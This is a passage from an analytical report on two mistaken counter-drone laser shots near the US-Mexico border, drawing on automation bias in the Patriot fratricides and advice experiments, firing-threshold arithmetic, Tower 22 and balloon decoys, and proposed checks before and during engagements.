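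Expectation can even lead a crew to overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling operators to trust the machine less would not have saved the airliner.

Adding people to the chain can weaken a check if it is unclear who is responsible for it. Suppose a careful operator working alone confirms 10% of false alarms. If a commander is added and each relies on the other to be careful, each might confirm half of the false alarms they see. Together they would let 25% through, two and a half times as many as the operator did alone. The accounts of the El Paso case don't specify whether CBP, the Army or the Pentagon was supposed to confirm that the object was a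 drone.

### How many seconds are left

A drone flying at 20 metres a second that a sensor first detects at 2 kilometres will reach the crew in 100 seconds. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The system needs time to form a track and point its cameras, and the laser needs time to burn through. The crew will also want to stop the drone before it is overhead. The time left for a decision is

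decision time = (first distance − stopping distance) / speed − tracking time − laser time

No public source gives these times for the lasers in Texas. As an illustration, we can assume 20 seconds for tracking and pointing, 10 seconds for the laser, and a crew that wants the drone down by the time it is 500 metres away.

| Object flying straight at the crew | First detected at | Time until it is 500 m away | Time left to decide |
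|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 20 m/s | 4 km | 175 s | 145 s |
| Drone at 20 m/s | 2 km | 75 s | 45 s |
| Drone at 20 m/s | 1 km | 25 s | None |
| Drone at 40 m/s | 2 km | 38 s | 8 s |
| Balloon drifting at 8 m/s | 2 km | 188 s | 158 s |

Forty-five seconds may be enough to look at a picture, but the picture is poor for most of that time. With the camera described earlier, a small drone appears wide enough at 875 metres for an operator to recognize it about half the time. It reaches that distance 56 seconds after the first detection. To bring the drone down before it comes within 500 metres, the crew has to start the laser when the drone is 700 metres away, less than 9 seconds later.

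A telephone call doesn't depend on the picture. A one-minute call would take longer than the 45 seconds, but a colleague could finish one in time by placing it at the first detection, 65 seconds before the beam starts.

A slow object gives the crew much more time. The balloon in the table leaves more than two and a half minutes, and the crew faces no deadline if a balloon drifts past or a drone hovers a kilometre away to film. Nobody has published the speed or course of either object in Texas, so it is not known whether the crews were short of time. If the first object was drifting on a light wind, they probably weren't, unless they believed it might suddenly speed up.

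### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind involve a much larger weapon, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. An operator has to authorize each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to control every step.

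During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired under its rules for self-defence.

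The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power and that the Tornado's crew thought the equipment was working normally. The British inquiry also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training. The battery was operating in "autonomous mode", according to FlightGlobal. The article connects this with the battery's communications equipment, so the phrase probably means that the crew was working apart from other units, not that the missiles launched automatically.

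#### The F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing.

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

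An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. The missile could not launch until a person acted, but this human check failed because the person didn't know that the action was a decision to fire.

#### What investigators concluded

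The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The gap is another effect of the base rate.

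The board identified three main weaknesses:

- The IFF system then in use, Mode 4, performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

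For the third weakness, the board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Hawley agrees that the Army trusted Patriot naively, but he is less hopeful about putting a person in charge of it. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who rarely control the system are slow to notice problems and take over. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

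After 2003 the Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board independently agreed with him about how the Army had taught crews to trust the software.

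More human control also risked delaying the response to real attacks. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. The batteries had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in that war, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

The comparison with the Texas lasers is imperfect because a Patriot crew in automatic mode had to stop a shot that would otherwise happen, while the crew of a LOCUST, as CBS News saw it used, has to pick the target and fire. That is roughly the operator involvement the board asked for, and the laser crews still made two mistakes. Hawley's point about training may therefore be more relevant to Texas. He wants crews to practise on "tough cases" that teach them when to distrust the system.

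### Experiments with advice from people and machines

Accidents show that operators sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised on five images and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

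Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was wrong as often as it was right, it contradicted them about half the time, so they changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those with the highest scores 16%. More self-confident people also deferred less. Participants who got every practice image right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. These effects are modest, and the main model explains only about 2% of the variation in who changed an answer.

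Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily making a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The experiment also used no real sensor data, attached no consequences to the answers, and gave participants no option to call an aircraft neutral or unknown.

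Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary people were a fair stand-in for the junior soldiers who do such work. Their later study with Laura Resnick Samotin gives reason to doubt that. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

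| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 18% | 8% |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 15% to 21% | 4% to 12% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but these are only a rough measure of skill because they are based on five images.

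The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be, which is sensible if the description is true. They changed their answers almost twice as often for the "extensively" tested adviser, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A maker's impressive test results could mislead a crew in the same way if the tests didn't include balloons.

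The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust is a bigger problem than trust, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total for the cadets is 516, almost exactly the number of AI trials in all the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The 45% therefore seems to include people who kept their answer because they already agreed with the AI.

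Even the cadets' 8% may be too low for a weapon crew. Participants in these experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice. A weapon's software may show its label first, so the operator has no earlier judgement to defend. A crew also faces danger, fatigue and superiors who want results.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested serving counter-drone operators with balloons or unannounced friendly drones. Such a test could directly measure how many false alarms operators confirm.

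It is also unknown whether automation bias played a part in Texas. Kahn and colleagues caution that an operator who follows an order to trust a machine isn't showing automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever gave the order. The same would apply if the soldiers at Fort Hancock were under orders to treat every unannounced drone as hostile.

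## When it is right to fire under doubt

Asking operators to check more carefully would prevent some wrongful engagements, but the delay can let a hostile drone reach its target. Shooting down a friendly quadcopter is also usually less harmful than letting a hostile drone through, because the army can buy another quadcopter, while the hostile drone may kill soldiers.

Attackers can exploit caution, too. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), written testimony to the Senate, the head of Northern Command said that it is hard to tell who owns a small drone, and that states and other groups have used this to delay a response. If defenders don't fire at anything that might be harmless, attackers will try to make their drones look harmless. After a drone killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024, the Israeli news site Mako reported that an early inquiry was examining whether the air force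 had failed to class the drone as a threat because it flew along an international air route.

### The firing threshold

A crew that is unsure can compare the average cost of firing with the average cost of holding fire. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, W the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a missed threat. Suppose that a shot at a hostile drone always works. Firing then costs W if the object is harmless and nothing if it is hostile, which averages (1 − p)W. Holding fire costs M if the object is hostile, which averages pM. Firing is better when

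(1 − p)W < pM, or p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio of W to M matters, so W and M need no particular unit. With W = 1 and M = 9, the crew should fire if the object is more than 10% likely to be hostile. With W = 9 and M = 1, it should fire only above 90%.

A low threshold leads to many wrongful engagements even when crews decide well. Suppose hitting a harmless object does 1 unit of harm (W = 1), letting a hostile drone through does 9 (M = 9), and a crew meets 100 objects that are each 15% likely to be hostile. Firing at all of them does about 85 units of harm, because about 85 are harmless. Holding fire does about 135, because about 15 hostile drones get through. Every shot is therefore justified, even though about 85 of them hit harmless objects. Whether a shot hit a hostile drone or a harmless object doesn't prove whether the decision to fire was good.

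The formula's assumptions seldom hold exactly. If a shot at a hostile drone works only half the time, firing prevents only half of M on average, and the 10% threshold rises to 18%. The formula also assumes that shooting down a hostile drone harms nobody else, that the crew must decide immediately, and that it knows *p*. If the threshold lies between 20% and 90%, an operator who feels 90% sure that a target is hostile when the true probability is 20% will fire when it would be better to hold fire.

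### What waiting is worth

Crews can often wait and gather more evidence. Suppose that a phone call or a closer look will reveal for certain whether the object is hostile, and let *q* be the probability that a hostile drone does its damage before the answer arrives. Waiting then costs pqM on average. It is better than firing at once when

q < (1 − p)W / (pM)

| Probability that the object is hostile | Highest risk worth taking by waiting, if W = 1 and M = 9 | Highest risk worth taking by waiting, if W = 9 and M = 1 |
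|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | Any |
| 50% | 11% | Any |
| 90% | 1.2% | Any |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% |

The risk *q* depends mostly on what the object is doing. It is close to 100% for an attack drone a few seconds from a barracks, and close to zero for a drone that hovers a kilometre away to film.

Real checks are also sometimes wrong, which weakens the case for waiting. If a check mistakes 5% of hostile drones for harmless objects and 10% of harmless objects for hostile drones, the 11% in the table falls to about 5%.

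Some checks are not worth any delay because their result couldn't change the decision. Suppose a crew with a 10% threshold for firing is 90% sure that an object is hostile, and a check correctly identifies 80% of hostile drones and 90% of harmless objects. If the result is "harmless", the object is still 67% likely to be hostile, so the crew would fire anyway.

### A base under attack and a city airport

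Conditions at a base under attack favour firing early. Missing a hostile drone can get people killed, while a mistaken shot may destroy a friendly drone or a balloon. Troops there have good reason to expect hostile drones, and a drone flying straight at them leaves little time to check what it is.

By contrast, a suspected smuggling drone near a city airport may be carrying drugs or filming a patrol, so letting it go usually does limited harm. W includes harm to airliners and to people below, plus the loss of the object. The drone is also unlikely to become much more dangerous during a two-minute phone call.

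Using the base's rule in the city can be worse than never firing. In the earlier example of a detection system, half of the alarms were false. At the base, where W = 1 and M = 9, firing on 100 such alarms gives a total loss of 50, while holding fire gives 450. In the city, where W = 9 and M = 1, firing gives a loss of 450, while holding fire gives 50.

Some of the harm in the city can happen even if the target is hostile, because the beam may reach an aircraft and the wreck may cause damage where it lands. The crew takes this risk with every shot. If it accounts for half a unit of the 9, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. If it accounts for more than M, the crew should hold fire even when it is certain that the target is hostile. The safety assessment that the FAA and the Pentagon announced in April 2026 suggests that proper controls keep the risk to airliners low, which would reduce this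 part of the harm.

Letting a drone fly near an airport can also be very dangerous. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots' union, said he worried more about an airliner hitting a drone than about counter-drone weapons, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*. But that danger depends on where the drone flies, so a hobbyist's drone in the landing path is as dangerous as a smuggler's.

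The right threshold for smuggling drones depends heavily on how many are armed. Suppose an unarmed drone does 1 unit of harm and an armed one does 1,000. If one hostile drone in 100 is armed, M averages about 11, and the city threshold falls from 90% to 45%. Brett Velicovich, who founded a drone company, told the Associated Press that an attacker could buy a drone for a few hundred dollars and do great harm at a major public event. Such attacks may be less likely at the border, because Guillot wrote in his testimony that cartels probably try to avoid fighting US forces, though they had increased their harassment of US personnel and might grow bolder under pressure. Neither man estimated how many drones are armed.

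### Tower 22

The January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, shows how much harm a missed threat can do. A drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that US forces may have confused it with a returning American drone. But in early February a preliminary investigation concluded that the base had never detected it, probably because it flew too low for an outdated radar, according to The Intercept (2024).

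The Army's later investigation contradicts the claim that the base never detected the drone, and it does not confirm that anyone took it for an American one. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried The Washington Post's account of the investigation report, but the Army withheld over half of the report's more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following the US drone home. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, but the team kept watching the US drone and kept a powerful camera pointed at it. Nobody assessed the object or told people to take cover, and the explosion came at 5:35.

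The returning drone seems to have distracted the team, and the militants may have timed the attack for that moment. Members of the team told investigators that they hadn't seen the attacking drone, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. If one of those objects was the drone, the team misjudged what it was or how far away it was, not who owned it.

A lower firing threshold would probably not have saved the soldiers. The team never estimated how likely the object was to be hostile, so it had nothing to compare with a threshold. The base also had only electronic counter-drone defences. Four months earlier, the Army's regional command had refused it a system that could shoot drones down, because troops preparing to deploy needed the only one available. But the investigation supports giving crews clearer authority. An enlisted leader was in charge that night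 instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

The crew could have sounded an alarm with much less evidence than a shot requires. If a false alarm does harm A, and taking cover prevents harm H in a real attack, sounding the alarm is worthwhile when *p* is above A / (A + H). For example, if M = 9, taking cover prevents half of that harm, and a false alarm does 0.05 of harm through lost sleep, the threshold is about 1%. It shouldn't be much lower, because people may stop going to the bunkers if false alarms send them there every night.

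No firing threshold helps against a drone that nobody detects. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports an Army review's finding that radar had not detected the drone. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers, but a loudspeaker announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike.

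### Balloons as weapons and decoys

An object correctly labelled a balloon may still be dangerous. In a post of 7 November 2026, reproduced by the Latvian site bb.lv, Ukraine's official defence account said the country uses balloons to carry strike drones deep behind Russian lines and release them near their targets.

*Weaponizing the Westerlies*, a Ukrainian report published by Euromaidan Press in May 2026, said more than 1,000 balloons had been launched into Russia. Their loads included attack drones, bombs, radar decoys and radio repeaters that help other drones stay in contact with their pilots. Viktor Kevliuk, a retired Ukrainian colonel, confirmed on the record that balloons support medium-range and deep strikes, but the other sources were anonymous.

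bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine tests balloon-launched drone system to extend strike range* (2026) relays military bloggers' reports of one trial. A balloon reportedly carried a Hornet attack drone about 42 kilometres and released it at an altitude of 8 kilometres, roughly doubling its usual range of 150 kilometres. The balloon covered only 42 of the extra kilometres, so most of the gain would have had to come from the drone's height at release.

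Russian accounts describe similar balloons but give little proof of what they carried. UNN's *Z-каналы жалуются, что Украина начала доставлять дроны в тыл РФ* reports that pro-war Russian channels warned in May 2026 of small balloons that might carry Hornets, but Ukraine had not officially confirmed this at the time. Kyiv Independent's *Russian airports closed amid alleged Ukrainian balloon and drone raid* reports that when several Moscow airports halted flights on 9 October, a Russian outlet claimed that reconnaissance balloons from Ukraine had been shot down north of the city, while Moscow's mayor mentioned only 15 drones.

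Ukraine accuses Russia of using balloons too. Ukraine's border service said one flying in from Belarus carried a relay station for Russian attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is using Belarus as a launch pad for signal-relay balloons*.

Some balloons probably do carry attack drones, given Ukraine's own statement and the Russian complaints. Their number and effectiveness are much less certain, because those claims come mainly from Ukrainians with a reason to impress. Russia had already reported shooting down five Ukrainian balloons in April 2024, and Russian media said they carried explosives, according to the Associated Press' *Russia reports downing 5 Ukrainian military balloons* (2024).

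Balloons can also serve as decoys. In February 2023 Russia flew balloons over Kyiv carrying corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send a radar wave back the way it came. A reflector with three triangular plates and inner edges 20 centimetres long can have a radar cross-section of about 7 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, more than 50 times that of the round foil balloon described earlier. The War Zone's *Balloons Shot Down Over Ukraine Point To New Russian Tactics* explains that such balloons make it harder for defenders to decide what to deal with first.

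The Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Ihnat, argued for shooting the balloons down because radar could not show whether they carried weapons, Coffee or Die reported. During missile attacks on a capital city, M is large enough to make that reasonable. But decoys are meant to draw fire. An anonymous source told Euromaidan Press, speaking of the Ukrainian balloons, "You want to be detected." Each missile fired at a decoy is no longer available for a real attack.

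Recognizing a balloon is still useful in that situation because it lets the crew pick a cheaper weapon. In the BBC's *Russian balloons over Kyiv in new wave of attacks*, Ukraine's air force spokesman said that radar had correctly identified the balloons by size and speed, and that defenders had used bullets instead of missiles at least twice. Russia has used a drone to bring down a Ukrainian balloon at about 8 kilometres, according to a video described by UNIAN. A laser shot, at about $3, would also be a cheap way to destroy a decoy, though a laser can burn only one object at a time.

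None of these accounts is about the Mexican border. If one balloon in 1,000 there were hostile, an object correctly labelled "balloon" would have a 0.1% chance of being hostile, a hundredth of even the 10% threshold.

### Faster authority or prior coordination

Commanders were asking for more freedom to act long before the Texas shootings. DefenseScoop reported that Guillot told Congress in 2025 that restrictions based on flight safety and privacy had created "significant vulnerabilities". He also said that only about half of bases had the legal status needed to use weapons against drones. The War Zone's *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border* reports that he sought permission to shoot down cartel drones over the border as well. Senator Tom Cotton compared a drone over a base to a terrorist driving a dump truck through its gate, and said people would expect the commander to stop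 the terrorist by force. Cotton and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sponsored a bill to give commanders authority to use force against drones, according to The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander advocates for expanded authorities and investment in UAS countermeasures*.

The Pentagon's December 2025 guidance gave them much of what they wanted. Commanders may now judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances", and unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility counts as a threat, according to the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. The director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said such flights are a surveillance threat even before they cross the facility's perimeter.

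A broader definition of "threat" should make commanders more careful about firing, because the average threat is then less harmful. Suppose W = 1 and an attack drone does 9 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 10%. Now suppose the definition also covers drones that only film, which do half a unit of harm each and make up nine in ten threats. M, the average harm per threat, falls to 1.35 and the threshold rises to 43%, so a commander who keeps using 10% will fire too readily.

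Aviation officials and some legislators want agencies to settle the danger to aircraft before anyone uses the weapon. At a hearing on 19 March 2026, Senator Jack Reed said the military's lasers had been used at the border despite explicit objections from the FAA, which had warned of a grave risk of death or permanent injury (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command*, 2026). Guillot told the same hearing that new powers and policies had helped troops defeat 93 drones that crossed the border and threatened US personnel, though he put the number at more than 100 in his written statement. Neither figure shows how much harm the troops prevented, which depends on what the drones were going to do.

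The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Velicovich wants to "simplify the authorities" so that everyone knows who is in charge and can act faster. Laser Wars similarly warns that unclear responsibilities can cause deadly hesitation. The FAA's safety review takes place before a crew has seen any object, so it need not delay the decision to fire. But the review can take months, and a base that isn't allowed to use its weapon in the meantime may have no other defence. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade group for drone makers, supports wider use of counter-drone equipment with "proper oversight and intensive training", The Independent reports.

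Commanders' incentives may also push them towards firing. Cotton said the bill would hold them accountable for protecting their bases, and in his November 2026 memorandum Hegseth tells officials to record delays as a risk. Both make commanders answer for missed threats, while a mistaken shot may mainly hurt a hobbyist, another agency or people on the ground. If a commander near a city counts only a third of W for that reason, the commander's threshold for firing drops from 90% to 75%.

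## Checks that could have stopped these shots

The two Texas crews made different mistakes, so few checks could have stopped both shots. Better evidence about the object could have prevented the shot at the balloon, but preventing the shot at the CBP drone required information from its owner.

Checks that people complete before a shift don't delay a shot, but a last-minute check gives a hostile drone more time to arrive.

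### Before deployment

In a realistic test, the crew would not be told what each object was. Testers out of sight would launch foil balloons, friendly drones and mock hostile drones in random order. The crew would follow its full procedure with the laser disabled and decide whether to fire. Some of the friendly drones should fly without a flight notice, as CBP's reportedly did at Fort Hancock.

Such a test could take about 30 hours. If crews hold fire on 59 balloons in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the crews would fire at fewer than 5% of similar balloons. At ten minutes per launch, the balloons take about ten hours, and 59 friendly drones and 59 hostile ones take about 20 more. The test needs hostile drones because a crew that never fired would get a perfect score on the balloons and friendly drones.

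The Army could then set pass marks for both kinds of error. For example, a weapon might have to hold fire on 95% of harmless objects and stop 90% of hostile drones. The Army could publish these marks, and whether each weapon met them, without telling smugglers the weapon's detection range.

Testers can't control when birds fly past, so they have to count the ones that do. Sandia National Laboratories' *Counter-UAS Technologies* (2019), a presentation on work for the US Department of Energy, lists surveys of the site and its background as part of testing. A survey near the Texas border could also count balloons.

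Europe's test method, CWA 18150, could serve as a starting point because users can add their own scenarios, according to *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025). Police pilots also flew some blind missions during its field trials. But the method measures false positives by how long they last. A system that correctly tracked a drone for 10 minutes and misidentified a balloon as a drone for 30 seconds would have 95% precision, even though half of its reports were wrong and 30 seconds could be long enough for a laser shot.

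The European method also stops at identification, so it doesn't test whether a crew would fire. The article calls this limit "highly artificial". The trial results are not public because the organizers consider them sensitive.

The same launches could train crews if an instructor told them after each decision what the object was. Soldiers on the border may seldom find this out on the job, especially when a drone flies home after being jammed. The military had trained the CBP personnel before they fired near Fort Bliss, CBS News reported, so training alone did not prevent that mistake. Nobody has published what the training covered. Soldiers spent two weeks learning to use P-HEL, and an extra day or two of balloons and unannounced friendly drones would lengthen a course like that only modestly.

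### Before each shift

The cheapest time to prevent the Fort Hancock mistake was before the drone took off. A shared list of government flights could work like this:

1. The CBP pilot enters the drone's model, area, height and flying time in a list that every agency with drones or counter-drone weapons on that stretch can read.
2. The laser crew confirms that it has seen the entry.
3. The pilot takes off only after receiving the confirmation.
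4. The pilot closes the entry after landing.

The confirmation helps ensure that someone reads the notice. Closing the entry keeps the crew from mistaking a later hostile drone for the listed one. These steps might take the pilot two minutes on the ground. For a secret flight, the entry could give a block of airspace and a time but leave out the purpose.

After the Fort Hancock shot, the FAA set up a procedure for warning soldiers about air ambulances and rescue aircraft in the same area, which is some evidence that advance notice is practical. A complete list would also have to include any drones that Mexican forces fly near the border. Corpi reports that the United States and Mexico have shared information and patrolled their own sides in simultaneous "mirror operations" since February 2025.

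#### A common air picture

An operations centre can combine the flight list with tracks from every agency's sensors on one map. Without the list or the drones' own positions, a CBP drone would appear on the map as another unlabelled dot.

The map also has to reach the people operating the weapon. Brigadier General Matt Ross told CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, that patrol leaders on the border had said they most lacked a way to see on a mobile device what the operations centre could see. Ross was talking about patrols, not laser crews, but his account shows that information can reach headquarters without reaching soldiers in the field.

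#### A person to call

Each agency could name one officer per shift who knows about all of its drone flights and can answer questions about them. The laser crew would call that officer at the start of the shift to check that the line works, which takes about a minute.

A hotline may not work when someone needs it. After two Army helicopters forced an airliner to abort its landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport in May 2025, officials discovered that the hotline between the airport's control tower and the Pentagon's helipad had not worked for years. The letter from Senator Duckworth's office asking inspectors general to investigate the Texas shots cites this failure.

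#### Firing zones and hours

Agencies can also separate drones and lasers by place and time. For example, CBP might keep its drones out of one stretch of border from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., and the laser crew would fire only there and during those hours. The zone needs a margin around it because a drone straying at 20 metres a second would fly 2.4 kilometres if its pilot took two minutes to notice and warn the crew.

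This doesn't delay the laser crew's shot, but CBP can't watch the zone from the air, and the Army can't use the laser outside it. It suits planned operations better than chases, when agents may need a drone overhead immediately.

### Before the shot

#### What is the object?

A crew could require at least one sign that an object is a drone: a radar echo from rotors, steady movement against the wind, or an image sharp enough to show its arms. The operator would name the sign when asking for permission to fire. A software label would not count, because many classifiers have no balloon category.

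The wind test needs some tracking time to be useful. In the earlier example, tracking the object for 20 seconds instead of 5 would cut the error in its measured speed from 2.8 to 0.7 metres a second, though any error in the wind reading would remain.

Requiring a positive sign that an object is a drone would let some hostile drones escape, such as one hovering on a calm day too far away for a clear picture. Troops at a base under attack may reasonably decide not to wait for such a sign. The check also does not protect friendly drones. The CBP drone would probably have passed it, which might have made the soldiers more confident that they should fire.

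Agreement between two sensors is the strongest evidence of a drone when a balloon would affect them differently. Ross said his task force is trying out passive radar, which detects disturbances in radio signals already in the air. A foil balloon would disturb those signals too, so agreement between passive and ordinary radar would be weak evidence of a drone. He also mentioned acoustic sensors, which can detect the sound of rotors. A balloon is silent, so rotor noise matching a radar detection would be stronger evidence, but microphones can pick up a small drone only at short range. Once both sensors have detected the object, software can compare their readings in a second or two.

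A second person can catch a misread image by judging it before seeing the software's label or hearing the operator's opinion. This person would watch the raw video and choose "drone", "balloon", "bird" or "can't tell", and the crew would fire only if both people independently chose "drone". The check might delay a shot by 10 seconds.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. The West Point cadets gave their own answers before receiving AI advice, but the experiment did not compare them with cadets who saw the advice first. No one seems to have published a test of it with a counter-drone crew.

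#### Whose is it?

Every new track could start as "unknown", and only a person could change it to "hostile", after entering a reason such as "flying straight at the patrol". Entering a reason takes a few seconds. A missing flight notice or a failure to reply would not be enough on its own. If the soldiers at Fort Hancock had orders to treat every unannounced drone as hostile, this rule would have made them look for further evidence.

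While the operator studies the object, a colleague can give the other agencies its position, height and course and ask whether it is theirs. A phone call might take a minute, but a message to every government drone pilot's tablet, with a button for claiming the drone, might take 10 seconds. Nobody would claim a balloon, so an unclaimed object should stay classified as "unknown".

#### Jamming first

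If a crew has time, it can jam an object before firing a laser at it. Jamming equipment is already on the border, where the laser complements it, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. Many drones fly back to their starting point when they lose their radio link. If CBP's drone had done that, the soldiers might have followed it on camera to a Border Patrol crew on the American side.

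Jamming is less useful for identifying a balloon, which would keep drifting as before. The crew might then suspect a balloon or conclude that the object was a drone flying without a radio link. Jamming can also make a friendly drone behave strangely, as it did to the Switchblade in Ukraine.

Jamming also has a military drawback. Colonel Felicio, quoted in The Daily Wire, complains that a drone sent home by a jammer can come back, whereas the laser keeps it from being used again. For a drone that only films, that risk may be worth taking to avoid destroying another agency's aircraft.

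Soldiers can also look for the pilot. Ross prefers to go after the pilot before the drone, and described a recent case in which a team traced a drone's control station on a military base and caught the person flying it. A similar search near Fort Hancock might have led to CBP. But a search can take far longer than a phone call, and it fails if the drone needs no radio signal from the ground.

#### How to fit the checks into a minute

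A crew can do most of these checks at the same time. In the earlier example of a drone first detected at 2 kilometres and flying at 20 metres a second, the crew has 65 seconds before it must start the laser. The wind test (20 seconds), the call (60 seconds) and the second opinion (10 seconds) would take 90 seconds if done one after another. If different people start the call and the wind test immediately, all three checks can finish within the 60 seconds the call takes.

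This leaves only 5 seconds to spare, and the image may not be clear until the last 9 seconds. If the drone were faster or detected later, the crew would have to rely mainly on what it had arranged before the shift.

### During and after the shot

The operator can switch the laser off if someone recognizes a mistake while the beam is on, but there are only a few seconds to do so, and a balloon's thin film may fail before anyone reacts. Switching it off could have saved the CBP drone only if someone from CBP had been following the engagement and could reach the crew instantly.

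Automatically blocking the beam before it starts would be more useful. The safety system tested at White Sands did this when an airliner entered the laser's one-degree tracking angle, according to the defence news site SOFX. Engineers could try to extend this system to friendly drones by feeding it the drones' positions.

The positions would have to be recent, because one degree spans only about 35 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres, and a drone flying across it at 15 metres a second takes just over two seconds. With older positions, the system would need a wider angle, which would also protect any hostile drone flying near a friendly one.

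#### Learning from each shot

The system should automatically save the radar tracks, the video, the labels on the screen, the crew's conversations and the time of each decision. This doesn't slow the decision, and it would give investigators the kind of evidence that outsiders lack for both Texas shots.

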